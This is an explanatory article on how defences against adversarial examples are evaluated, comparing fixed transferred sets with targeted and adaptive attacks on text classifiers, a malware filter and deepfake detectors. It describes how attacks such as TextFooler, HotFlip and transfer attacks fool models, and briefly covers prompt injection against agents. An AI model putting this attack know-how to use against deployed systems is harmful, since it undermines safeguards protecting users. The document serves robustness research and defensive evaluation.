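# Fixed sets of adversarial examples versus targeted attacks in evaluating defences

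## What are fixed adversarial sets and targeted attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong even though the correct answer stays the same. The best-known cases are photographs with added noise, too faint for a person to see, that makes a classifier mistake, for example, a pig for an airliner. A defence is anything designers add to a model or its training to make such changes fail.

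Researchers commonly test a defence in one of two ways. They can run the defended model on a fixed set of adversarial examples that fooled other models, or they can attack the defended model itself. In both cases, they count how many examples the model gets right. The two tests can give different results, and researchers have not always reported which one they ran.

### A changed film review

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) attacked a sentiment classifier, a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. The classifier had correctly labelled the sentence "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort", but its label changed when they replaced "pleasing" with "satisfying". A human reader would judge both versions the same way, because the review is just as lukewarm after the change.

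Replacing "good" with "bad" in a sentence that praises a film would also change the classifier's verdict, but the new verdict would be correct. The attacker therefore needs rules to preserve the sentence's meaning. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only when the two words were the same part of speech and lay close together in a numerical map of word meanings, and they did not replace function words. Other text attacks misspell words, on the assumption that a reader will mentally correct the typo and the model won't.

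The rules on what an attacker may change depend on who the attacker is supposed to be. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts these rules into four kinds: the change must preserve meaning, keep the grammar intact, leave most of the characters in place, or not look suspicious to a reader. Someone trying to get an essay past a plagiarism checker needs grammatical text. People who swap pirated documents know the files have been altered and don't care, so those changes can look suspicious. For images, the usual rule is simpler and limits how much any pixel may change. The test is pointless without such a limit because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes, an attacker could change the picture so much that it no longer shows the same thing.

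Whether two published numbers are comparable also depends on the rules. TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack, had a higher reported success rate than the earlier GeneticAttack, but it also accepted looser synonyms (a similarity threshold of 0.5 against 0.75). Morris and colleagues pointed out that the higher rate could reflect a better search or just looser rules.

Once the rules are settled, every input $x$ has a set $B(x)$ of permitted versions, including $x$ itself. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, spell this out for text: each word has a short list of allowed replacements, and any combination of replacements counts. A model $f$ is robust at an input with correct label $y$ if

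$$f(x') = y \quad \text{for every } x' \in B(x),$$

and its robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which this holds. One permitted version that fools the model is enough to lose the input.

Even if each word has only a few permitted substitutes, a text can have a huge number of permitted versions. Under the rules of Jia and colleagues, the median review in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, has about $10^{31}$ versions, and the review with the most has $10^{271}$. An attack can't try them all, so it has to search for versions that fool the model, and it may miss some. The measured accuracy therefore either equals or overstates the true robust accuracy.

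Two commonly used measures, attack success rate and accuracy under attack, have different denominators. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the manual of an open-source attack library, gives an example. Of 200 film reviews, the model got 43 wrong before the attack. The attack was then run on the other 157 and succeeded on 128. Its success rate is therefore 128 out of 157, or 81.5%. The model's accuracy under attack is 29 out of 200, or 14.5%, because the reviews it initially got wrong also count against it. When evaluators run several attacks, the strict scoring method counts the model as failing on an input if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

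These definitions fit classifiers well but language-model agents less well. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser or an e-mail account. An attacker may try to make it obey an instruction planted in a web page, and then there is no single correct label to preserve. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add that research on attacking language models mostly sets no limit on the changes, and that human raters may disagree about what counts as a success. Evaluators of agents usually report attack success rates for a goal they specified in advance.

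### Fine-tuned models and their defences

Most people who build a text classifier start from a pretrained model, which has already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, and train it further on their own task. This second stage is called fine-tuning. BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models used in many of the experiments on text, have each been the base for many classifiers of reviews and news stories.

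Two fine-tuned models can therefore be closely related. They may share a base model but differ in their task data or training settings, or they may differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the training examples. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, built such closely related models to compare the two ways of testing. What a fixed set can reveal depends heavily on transfer, the extent to which adversarial examples made for one model also fool a related one.

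Some defences clean up the input before the model receives it, for example by smoothing an image or correcting the spelling of a text. Others try to detect tampering and refuse to answer, and others change the model's architecture. The most common approach in text classification is to change the training data, which Si and colleagues call adversarial data augmentation. The designers attack an ordinary fine-tuned model, add the examples that fooled it to the training data with the correct labels, and train again. This produces another fine-tuned model with the same base, and the designers want to know whether it is harder to fool.

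### What the attacker has to work with

Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate how changing any part of the input would affect the model's error. HotFlip works this way. With query access, one kind of black-box setting, the attacker can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs only query access. It submits altered versions of a text and uses the predicted label and the model's confidence to decide which words to replace.

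An attacker may also have neither, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) call "black box without probing" in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Such an attacker has to make examples on another model, perhaps one trained for the purpose, and hope that they transfer to the target. Schwinn and colleagues use the term "no-box" for an attacker with no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), adds a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.

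Carlini and colleagues argue that an evaluation should assume the attacker knows how the defence works, even if the attacker cannot inspect the model's parameters. This is Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography. Designers may keep a replaceable key secret, but they should not rely on keeping the method secret.

### The two protocols

Si and colleagues coined the terms "static attack evaluation" and "targeted attack evaluation" for the two ways of testing. Suppose a team wants to compare a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews in the ordinary way with a second model trained with a defence.

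Static attack evaluation runs as follows.

1. The team attacks the ordinary model, the source model, starting from a set of clean test reviews. For each review the attack searches for a permitted version that this model gets wrong.
2. The team saves the resulting texts with their correct labels. This is the fixed set.
3. The team gives the saved texts, unchanged, to the defended model and to any other model in the comparison, and records how many each gets right.

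The attack that produces a fixed set is finished before the defended model is involved, so researchers can use a set from one year to test models built the next.

Targeted attack evaluation reverses the order.

1. The team finishes training the defended model.
2. It runs the attack on that model, starting again from the clean reviews. The search now checks each candidate change against the defended model's own predictions.
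3. It records the defended model's accuracy under this attack, then returns to the clean reviews and repeats the whole procedure for the next model.

An attack run on model $f$ from clean input $x$ returns a text $A(f, x)$. If $f$ is an ordinary model and $g$ is a defended one, static evaluation scores $g$ on $A(f, x)$, while targeted evaluation scores it on $A(g, x)$. Static evaluation therefore uses the same texts for every model. In targeted evaluation, each model is tested on texts generated by attacking it, but the attack procedure, the clean reviews and the limits on changes stay the same.

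The distinction between fixed sets and targeted attacks does not depend on how much access the attack needs. Si and colleagues used TextFooler and a similar synonym-swapping method called PWWS, which see only the model's predictions and not its internals. They are still targeted attacks when someone runs them on the model under test. Conversely, an evaluator can build a fixed set with full access to the source model. Testing a defended model on that set still simulates an attacker who can neither inspect nor query the defended model, because the evaluator chose the changes without using it.

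Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) used the same division in *Robust Text Classification*, which tests an architecture that classifies a text by its similarity to learned typical cases. For the targeted test, they attacked each model directly. For the static test, they attacked three other fine-tuned models and kept only the examples that fooled all three, a rule known as a transferability filter.

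Fixed sets differ in which examples they include. Si and colleagues built theirs from a single source model and kept the reviews on which the attack failed, so the source model still gets some of the set right. If a set keeps only the examples that fooled its source model, that model scores zero by construction. Some sets are filtered further. The examples in *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions from text and images, were first generated by attacking one model, Jev, then selected based on transfer and finally reviewed for meaning.

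Both protocols were in wide use when Si and colleagues surveyed the literature on text. They list six papers that used the static protocol and seven that used the targeted one, and neither list is meant to be complete. Some authors had not stated which protocol they followed, and Si and colleagues had to e-mail several of them to find out. They blame this omission for confusion and even conflicting conclusions in the field. This is plausible, since both protocols produce a figure that a table can label "accuracy under attack", and readers cannot tell from the figure where the examples came from.

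### Targeted, rerun, adaptive

"Targeted" also has an older meaning, which is still more common in work on images. Kurakin and colleagues use it for an attack that aims at a particular wrong label, as when an attacker wants malicious software to pass as harmless. A non-targeted attack accepts any wrong label, as when someone only wants a photo classifier to fail. This distinction concerns the attacker's goal, while that of Si and colleagues concerns the model on which the attack runs, so an attack can be targeted in either sense, both or neither. For example, TextFooler run afresh on a defended news classifier is targeted in the sense of Si and colleagues but non-targeted in the older sense, because any wrong topic will do. With only two labels, as in film reviews, the older distinction disappears because there is only one wrong label. From here on, a targeted attack means one run afresh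 against the model being tested.

A targeted attack in this sense can be an off-the-shelf attack with its usual settings, in which case security researchers would not call it an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of that defence. If the designers then revise the defence, the attacker has to start again from the revised version.

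Some classifiers come with a detector for tampered inputs. A standard attack searches only for changes that fool the classifier, so the detector may catch every change it finds. That wouldn't show that the defence is sound, because an attacker who knows about the detector would search for changes that fool both at once, and the standard attack doesn't test whether any exist.

Carlini and colleagues give another case, gradient masking. Many white-box attacks follow the gradient, which measures how the model's error responds to small changes in the input. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the inputs that the model gets wrong. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail however often they are rerun, but an attacker who understands why can use the model's answers to queries instead. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider it insufficient to run existing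 attacks with default settings, because those attacks were tuned against earlier defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) go further and argue that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis. By contrast, a script can carry out Si and colleagues' protocol on any number of models.

The meaning of "static" has also drifted. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), a study of agents, static attacks are fixed templates for planted instructions, written without reference to the deployed defence. This is close to a fixed set. In *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026), which concerns attacks on the privacy of training data, a static evaluation tests whether a fixed attack still works once the defence is in place. Here the method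 is fixed, but the attacker may well apply it afresh to the defended model. A standard attack rerun on a new model is therefore static in this sense, though Si and colleagues would call it targeted.

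## What does a score on a fixed set measure?

Both kinds of test are ways of estimating robust accuracy. With $B(x)$ standing, as before, for the permitted versions of an input $x$, the robust accuracy of a model $f$ is

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in B(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}$ equals 1 if the model gives the version $x'$ the correct label $y$, and 0 otherwise. The minimum selects the worst version, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs.

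Evaluators can almost never compute this number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) notes that, under the usual limits on pixel changes, computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

### Two upper bounds

Let $S(x)$ be the versions of $x$ that a fixed set contains. Often there is only one. The model's score on the set is

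$$F_S(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\Big].$$

If everything in $S(x)$ also belongs to $B(x)$, this score can't be lower than $R(f)$, because the minimum over some of the versions can't be lower than the minimum over all of them. A model that fails on any text in the set loses that input under both formulas. If it gets every text in the set right, it keeps the input in $F_S(f)$ but may lose it in $R(f)$ because a version outside the set fools it. A score of 70% therefore means that robust accuracy is at most 70% and could be as low as zero.

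A targeted attack also gives only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under attack, because its search can miss adversarial examples that exist, and the evaluator counts every miss as a correct answer. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) compares this with ordinary test error. A model's error on a random sample of clean inputs is an unbiased estimate of its error in general, and a bigger sample brings the estimate closer to the truth. The estimation error in a robustness test comes mostly from the search. It always makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding more test inputs doesn't remove it.

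*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) explains that a stronger attack on an image classifier causes more errors, so the reported accuracy falls and becomes a tighter upper bound on the classifier's robust accuracy. In the paper's experiments, the median attack on an undefended classifier needed three steps. Some images are misclassified only after thousands of steps, and an evaluator who stops earlier will record them as robust.

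More effort doesn't tighten a fixed set's bound in the same way. Even an attack that found every input on which the source model is weak could miss inputs on which the defended model is weak. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether an evaluation would converge on the true value if the attacker had unlimited resources, and they think many evaluations with transferred examples fail this test.

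The targeted attack therefore usually gives the tighter bound, but a fixed set may contain a version that the targeted search missed. If that happens often, Carlini and colleagues advise evaluators to suspect a fault in the targeted attack.

The two tests must give the source model $f$ the same score, because both use the texts $A(f, x)$ that the attack returned when run against $f$. Si and colleagues report eight such pairs of scores, covering two source models, two collections of film reviews and two attacks, and every pair matches to the second decimal. These matches are not evidence that fixed sets are accurate, because each pair reports the same measurement twice. For example, BERT scores 3.48% on IMDB under TextFooler on both tests, because the attack failed on 17 of the 488 reviews.

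### How loose the bounds can be

For very small problems, researchers can find the true value by brute force and measure how far an upper bound lies from it. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, using small networks that classify sentences from film reviews. Their attacker could make up to three typing errors per sentence, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. No sentence had more than 1,436,026 permitted versions, so the researchers tried every one.

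They trained one of their models on examples from HotFlip, the white-box attack described earlier. It got 79.0% of the clean sentences right and 74.9% under a fresh HotFlip attack, but its true robust accuracy was 25.8%. They trained another model by a method that limits the damage from all permitted changes at once, and it scored 73.1% under both HotFlip and exhaustive search. Anyone choosing between the two by their scores under the targeted attack would have picked the first model, which was 1.8 points ahead, even though its true robust accuracy was 47 points lower.

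This is probably close to the worst case, because the evaluators used the same attack in training and in testing. Carlini and colleagues warn against this because a model can learn to resist one particular attack. The gap also depends on how many versions of a sentence are permitted. When Huang and colleagues allowed synonym swaps instead of typing errors, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and the gap for the HotFlip-trained model shrank to 2.2 percentage points (76.8% against 74.6%). Still, the typing-error result is a good reason not to treat accuracy under a targeted attack as the true value.

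A lower bound on robust accuracy helps when exhaustive search is impractical. Jia and colleagues calculated, for each layer of a network, a range wide enough to contain its values for every permitted version of a review. If even the worst values in the final range give the correct label, the model is provably robust on that review. Their best model scored 75.0% under a targeted attack and was provably robust on 74.2% of reviews, so its robust accuracy on those reviews lies between the two figures. For a similar model trained on randomly altered reviews, the figures were 35.2% and 0.3%, which leaves its robust accuracy much less certain. The attack might be missing many alterations that would fool the model, or the ranges might be too wide to prove much about a model that wasn't trained using them.

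Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, propose a check on the attack alone that takes less work. They alter the defended model slightly so that every input is certain to have an adversarial example within the limits, and run the original attack on it. If the attack can't find these examples, its failure on the unaltered model is only weak evidence of robustness. The attacks in eleven of the thirteen published evaluations they examined failed this check.

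### An example with 100 sentences

Suppose a team has a defended classifier and 100 sentences that it labels correctly in their original form. The team also has two fixed sets, each containing one altered version of every sentence. One set was made by attacking source model A and the other by attacking source model B. The team also runs a targeted attack on the defended model. Assume that all the altered sentences follow the rules and have the same correct labels as the originals.

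| Test | Sentences on which the model fails | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Set from source A | 30 | 70% |
| Set from source B | 22 | 78% |
| Both sets together | 40 | 60% |
| Targeted attack | 85 | 15% |

The third row uses the strict scoring method. Twelve sentences appear in both lists of failures, so the total number of sentences that fail is 30 + 22 − 12 = 40. Averaging the two scores would give 74%, which looks better than the score on set A alone and discards information. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend taking the worst result for each input.

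The 70% score on set A shows that at least 30 sentences have a permitted version that fools the model. It also measures exactly how well the model does against an attacker who can only replay the texts in that set. It doesn't show that the model would withstand other attacks on the remaining 70 sentences. Adding set B exposed ten more failures, and a set from a third source might expose others.

The targeted attack shows that robust accuracy on these sentences is at most 15%. It fooled the model on at least 45 sentences where neither fixed set did. It failed on the remaining 15, but another attack might succeed. If the fixed sets fool the model on 3 of those, the team should pool all the results and report 12%. Croce and colleagues follow this practice in their public ranking of image defences. They run four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the one before, and list any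 lower figure that somebody else has found.

None of the four scores rules out a robust accuracy of zero. For the same reason, they don't show which of two defences is better. If a second model scored 80% on set A, it would be better at resisting set A, but its robust accuracy could be higher or lower than the first model's.

All of this concerns these 100 sentences. Using the score to estimate performance on sentences in general adds sampling error. A score of 70% on 100 sentences has a margin of about nine points either way at the usual 95% confidence level, so small differences between models on a set of this size mean little.

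### When the bound breaks

The inequality holds only if the labels are correct, the changes stay within the rules, and nobody chose the test inputs based on whether an attack worked. If any of these conditions fails, a score can fall below the true robust accuracy instead of being an upper bound on it.

Incorrect labels are the most common problem in text. Morris and colleagues describe a film review in which TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling", among other swaps. The classifier's prediction changed from positive to negative, and the attack counted as a success. Many readers would also call the new version negative, so it doesn't belong in $B(x)$. Scoring it against the original label penalises a model for a correct answer and rewards a worse model that ignores the new word.

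Wrong labels are also more common among successful attacks. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), human judges rated texts altered by a search program and texts altered by people. Of the program's unsuccessful attempts, 98% kept the original sentiment, compared with 86% of its successful ones. For the texts altered by people, the figures were 90% and 58%. This makes sense because changing a text's meaning is an easy way to change a classifier's prediction. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports a small human check on financial sentences, in which only 59% of the texts from one attack and 50% from another kept their labels.

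The effect on the 100 sentences could be large. If only 59% of the successful texts had kept their labels, about 12 of the 30 failures on set A would be scoring mistakes, and the corrected score would be 82%. For the targeted attack, about 35 of the 85 successes would no longer count, and the score would rise from 15% to 50%. The targeted score changes more because that attack had more successes. Part of a reported gap between the two tests may therefore come from bad labels, and an evaluator has to ask people to read the texts to find out how much.

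Tests of language models have a similar weak point in the judge, a person or program that decides whether an attack achieved its goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that if the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge counts a share $t$ of the real successes and a share $u$ of the failures as successes, the expected reported rate is $t\alpha + u(1-\alpha)$. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But it makes different kinds of mistake on each system, so the reported success rates are 60% and 46%, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the second system is safer.

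Texts that go beyond the permitted changes invalidate the upper bound in the same way. When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's rules until people agreed that the altered texts kept their meaning and grammar, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A set made under the loose rules may therefore give a score far below a model's robust accuracy under the strict ones. Texts made under strict rules also satisfy looser ones, so their score is still an upper bound on robust accuracy under the looser rules, though a less informative one.

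An evaluator can check whether a text obeys the rules only if the rules define $B(x)$ clearly, and some attacks don't have such rules. The genetic attack that Jia and colleagues started from replaced one word at a time and chose each substitute from the neighbours of the current word, so after several replacements a word could be far from the original. Jia and colleagues instead used the original sentence to fix the list of allowed substitutes. They also tried grouping all words connected by a chain of neighbours, but one group contained 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

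The last condition concerns which inputs stay in the test. Suppose a defended model withstands every permitted change on exactly five of ten inputs, so its robust accuracy is 50%. An attack on some source model succeeds on four of the ten, and the compiler of the set discards the other six. If the defended model fails on three of the four adversarial texts that remain, it scores 25%, half its robust accuracy, because those four inputs were harder than the rest.

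The compiler may choose the altered versions in any way, including by how well they fool the source model, because $S(x)$ can be any part of $B(x)$. But if the compiler drops inputs, the score may no longer be an upper bound. A compiler who doesn't want to keep failed attempts can replace them with the clean text. Each clean text is a permitted version of itself, so the score over all ten inputs is again an upper bound.

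### Which inputs count

$R(f)$ averages over all inputs and counts an input that the model gets wrong before any attack as a loss, as Doldo and colleagues do. But Carlini and colleagues point out that papers differ on whether the model must first have classified the original input correctly.

If the attack runs only on inputs that the model first got right, the two common measures are linked by a simple formula:

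$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model has become more robust. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (Turbal, Mazur and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GPT-2-medium fine-tuned to recognise gender bias in text, with and without earlier training on a related task. The extra training raised the attack success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%, which suggests a weaker model. This rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Accuracy under attack also rose slightly, from 40.8% to 41.0%, because clean accuracy had risen from 74.3% to 80.6%. Accuracy under attack shows how many correct answers are left after an attack, but the success rate is the better guide to whether the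 training made correct answers more fragile.

Readers can't reliably tell from a score's name which denominator the evaluators used. In *S-GBT* (2026), a paper on a defence against word substitutions, "accuracy under attack" is the accuracy on 1,000 test samples that the model classified correctly before the attack. Turbal and colleagues use the same name for accuracy on all inputs. By the *S-GBT* definition, their two models would score 54.8% and 50.9%, and their ranking would reverse. Models are also tested on different inputs under this definition, because they classify different clean inputs correctly.

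The number of tries also affects a language model's score. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that an attack success rate usually counts the goals an attacker achieved, however many attempts each took. One study they criticise collected 392 responses per request. With that many tries, a request that gets a forbidden answer 1% of the time has about a 98% chance of getting at least one. A fixed list of prompts with one response each could therefore give the same model a very different score from a live attack that keeps the best of several hundred responses, even if the live attacker's prompts were no better.

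Some evaluators count only the attacks that succeeded on the source model. Suppose that in the 100-sentence example the attack fooled source A on 80 sentences, and that these include all 30 on which the defended model failed. The defended model then scores 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, instead of 70%. Its failure rate on those 80 sentences, 37.5%, is the transfer rate from source A to the defended model.

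## Do examples made for one fine-tuned model fool another?

In published experiments, between about a fifth and almost all of the adversarial examples made for one fine-tuned model also fool another, depending on the data, the attack and the number of source models. Two classifiers with the same base model, training data and settings can still fail on largely different texts.

### Changing only the random seed

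Si and colleagues compared the two protocols on BERT and RoBERTa, which are small and old by current standards. The comparison is still useful because the models in it differ very little. The researchers fine-tuned both models on SST-2, which contains single sentences from film reviews, and on IMDB, which contains whole reviews. They attacked all 1,821 test sentences in SST-2 but only 488 of IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, because attacking the longer texts was too slow.

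For each base model and collection, they attacked one fine-tuned model (the source model) with the synonym-swapping attacks PWWS and TextFooler, and saved the results as fixed sets. They then fine-tuned the base model twice more with the same data and settings but new random seeds, and tested each new copy on the fixed sets and under fresh attacks. Each cell in the table gives accuracy (%) on the fixed set, then accuracy under a fresh attack. The two figures are the same for the source models.

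| Model | SST-2, PWWS | SST-2, TextFooler | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, source | 19.17 | 5.66 | 23.36 | 3.48 |
| BERT, first copy | 44.98 / 18.73 | 45.36 / 3.46 | 69.88 / 25.61 | 76.64 / 1.64 |
| BERT, second copy | 45.63 / 20.26 | 45.80 / 2.97 | 65.78 / 30.12 | 76.23 / 2.46 |
| RoBERTa, source | 25.48 | 3.29 | 15.98 | 1.84 |
| RoBERTa, first copy | 50.47 / 31.03 | 41.63 / 5.82 | 65.57 / 27.46 | 77.46 / 3.48 |
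| RoBERTa, second copy | 50.69 / 32.13 | 40.91 / 9.34 | 73.36 / 17.21 | 76.64 / 2.87 |

On IMDB, the first BERT copy correctly classified 374 of the 488 TextFooler examples in the fixed set, but only 8 reviews when TextFooler attacked it directly. Changing the seed doesn't defend a model, but a team that relied on the fixed set would have credited the change with 73 points of extra robustness. Si and colleagues concluded that the attacks find examples specific to the model they attack, so a fixed set can't fully reveal a new model's weaknesses. They urged later researchers to use targeted evaluation.

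Dividing the copy's loss of accuracy by the source's gives a rough estimate of the transfer rate, which the table doesn't report. On IMDB under TextFooler, the first BERT copy's accuracy fell by 20 points (from 96.72% on clean reviews) and the source's by 94, so about 21% of the examples transferred. The estimates range from 21% to 42% on IMDB and from 52% to 64% on SST-2.

The best-known figures from this experiment come from the combination with the least transfer. On single sentences, more than half of the examples also fooled a reseeded copy. Even there, the fixed set greatly overstated robustness. Under TextFooler, it put the BERT copies' robustness at about 45%, while a fresh attack put it at about 3%.

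### What the fixed set made of a real defence

Si and colleagues also tested models trained with adversarial data augmentation. They report that these models did well on the fixed sets but poorly under fresh attacks, though they give figures only for the fresh attacks. With augmentation, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler rose from 2.97% to 9.01% on SST-2 and from 1.64% to 3.07% on IMDB. Under PWWS, it rose from 14.83% to 27.18% on SST-2 but only from 24.18% to 25.82% on IMDB.

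Augmentation roughly doubled RoBERTa's low scores under TextFooler, to 9.67% on SST-2 and 12.50% on IMDB, but RoBERTa's scores under PWWS fell by about three points on both datasets. That drop means little, because the three ordinary RoBERTa models in the table, which differ only in seed, range from 15.98% to 27.46% on IMDB under PWWS.

Si and colleagues call this kind of augmentation ineffective under targeted evaluation. That is fair for the film reviews but too strong for AG News, a collection of news stories on four topics. On AG News, augmentation raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 47.50% to 66.97% under a fresh PWWS attack, and from 25.53% to 44.61% under TextFooler.

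Their proposed defence adds blends of pairs of training texts, mixed as numbers inside the network. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy on IMDB under a fresh TextFooler attack from 6.35% to 51.84%, so a targeted attack can show an improvement. A fixed set leaves much less room to show one. Ordinary reseeded copies already score about 77% on the IMDB set, so a defended model that scored 80% would improve on them by only three points. Without a reseeded copy for comparison, a reader would measure the improvement from the source model's 2% or 3%.

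The labels are a weakness of the whole experiment, because substituting words can change which label is correct. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, examined four word-substitution attacks on BERT and judged that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve the meaning. The evaluator may therefore have recorded some correct verdicts as transfers. Such errors probably inflate transfer rates more on single sentences, where each word carries more of the meaning. They can't explain why so few examples transferred on IMDB, because the copies mostly gave the original label there.

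### Text classifiers of different designs

In earlier work on text, Jin and colleagues, who introduced TextFooler, found a moderate amount of transfer between models. Transfer was greater in textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) than in classification. *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), which introduced another word-substitution attack, reports the same difference between the tasks.

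Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, ran a much larger comparison, with 63 classifiers ranging from simple word-based networks to BERT and RoBERTa. For each source model, they attacked 1,000 texts, picked 500 successful examples at random and ran them on the other models. On news stories attacked with PWWS, an average of 39.6% of examples transferred within the BERT family (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT). Only 17% to 19% of examples made on the older networks fooled BERT-family models, while about 35% of those made on BERT-family models fooled the older networks. A fixed set built on older networks would therefore make BERT-family models look more robust than a set built on another BERT-family model.

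As a baseline, Yuan and colleagues also measured transfer between models that differed only in initialisation. They then measured how far the transfer rate fell when the source and target differed in one design choice. The largest drop came from changing how the models split text into units such as words or characters. This change lowered the rate on news stories by 28.6 percentage points under PWWS, but by only 3.0 points under a genetic attack, which keeps a pool of candidate texts and recombines them. How well examples transfer therefore depends partly on the attack, and a result obtained with PWWS or TextFooler may not hold for other methods.

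Adversarial examples transferred better when Yuan and colleagues attacked several models at once, using the average of the models' scores. In some cases these examples fooled an unseen model more often than examples made on a copy of that model trained with a different random seed. Most of the gain came from the first six source models.

They then derived a list of word replacements from the behaviour of one six-model group. Using the list requires no access to the target model. On news stories, it fooled the 63 classifiers 69.0% of the time on average, compared with 69.1% for PWWS run directly on each model. For BERT, the list succeeded 33.0% of the time and PWWS 33.2%. But a direct genetic attack fooled BERT 65.5% of the time, so the list only matched the weaker of the two direct attacks. Some replacements also look doubtful as synonyms, such as "mediocre" for "average" in a positive review.

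*SEP-Attack* (2026), however, counts only a few transfer attacks designed for text, all built on groups of source models. It describes the success rates of the earlier ones, including the list of replacements, as low. So attacking several source models helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fixed set that is nearly as hard to withstand as a direct attack.

### A malware filter

Gmail uses a small neural network called Magika to identify the type of an attached file, so that the right malware scanner can examine it. If Magika mistakes a PDF for something else, the file may go to a scanner that isn't built for PDFs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) tested how well file changes designed to fool one copy of the network worked on another. The copies were retrained, not fine-tuned from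 a shared base. They had the same design and similar training data, but different starting parameters and a different order of training examples.

The test used 1,130 files, ten of each of the 113 types that Magika recognised. With ten bytes changed, a direct attack succeeded 90% of the time. Examples made on one copy fooled another 35% of the time. These figures resemble those of Si and colleagues in that changing only the seed stopped most of the examples, although the target was just as easy to attack directly.

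When Nasr and colleagues made the changes against several copies at once, success on the unseen target rose with the number of copies and approached that of a direct attack. The limit on changes was the same in both cases, so the extra success didn't come from a looser limit.

Nasr and colleagues tried making the target model harder to imitate. Giving it a different architecture reduced transfer from a single source model, and so did having it read different parts of each file. An attacker who trained a large and varied collection of source models could still succeed more than 90% of the time against the second defence. The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before the network reads it. Attackers who trained many models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker with full access to the system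 could still succeed. The scrambling therefore protects specifically against transferred examples, and testing with only those would overstate the network's robustness.

### Deepfake detectors

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, systematically varied the relationship between source and target. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six backbones (the network designs the detectors are built on), two kinds of pretraining (on everyday photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of deepfake images. An attack succeeded if the target classified an image as manipulated before the attack and as authentic after it.

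They used two attacks with the same limit on pixel changes. AutoAttack is a standard bundle of attacks on image classifiers. CW-EOT searches for a change that clears the source's decision threshold by a set margin and still works when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or blurred with noise. Both attacks succeeded over 99% of the time on the source detectors. Averaged over all other sources, only 7.21% of AutoAttack attacks and 19.52% of CW-EOT attacks succeeded.

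The table shows how many percentage points higher the success rate was when the source and target models shared a characteristic, with the other measured characteristics matched.

| Characteristic in common | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Deepfake training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad architecture family | 3.73 | 7.12 |

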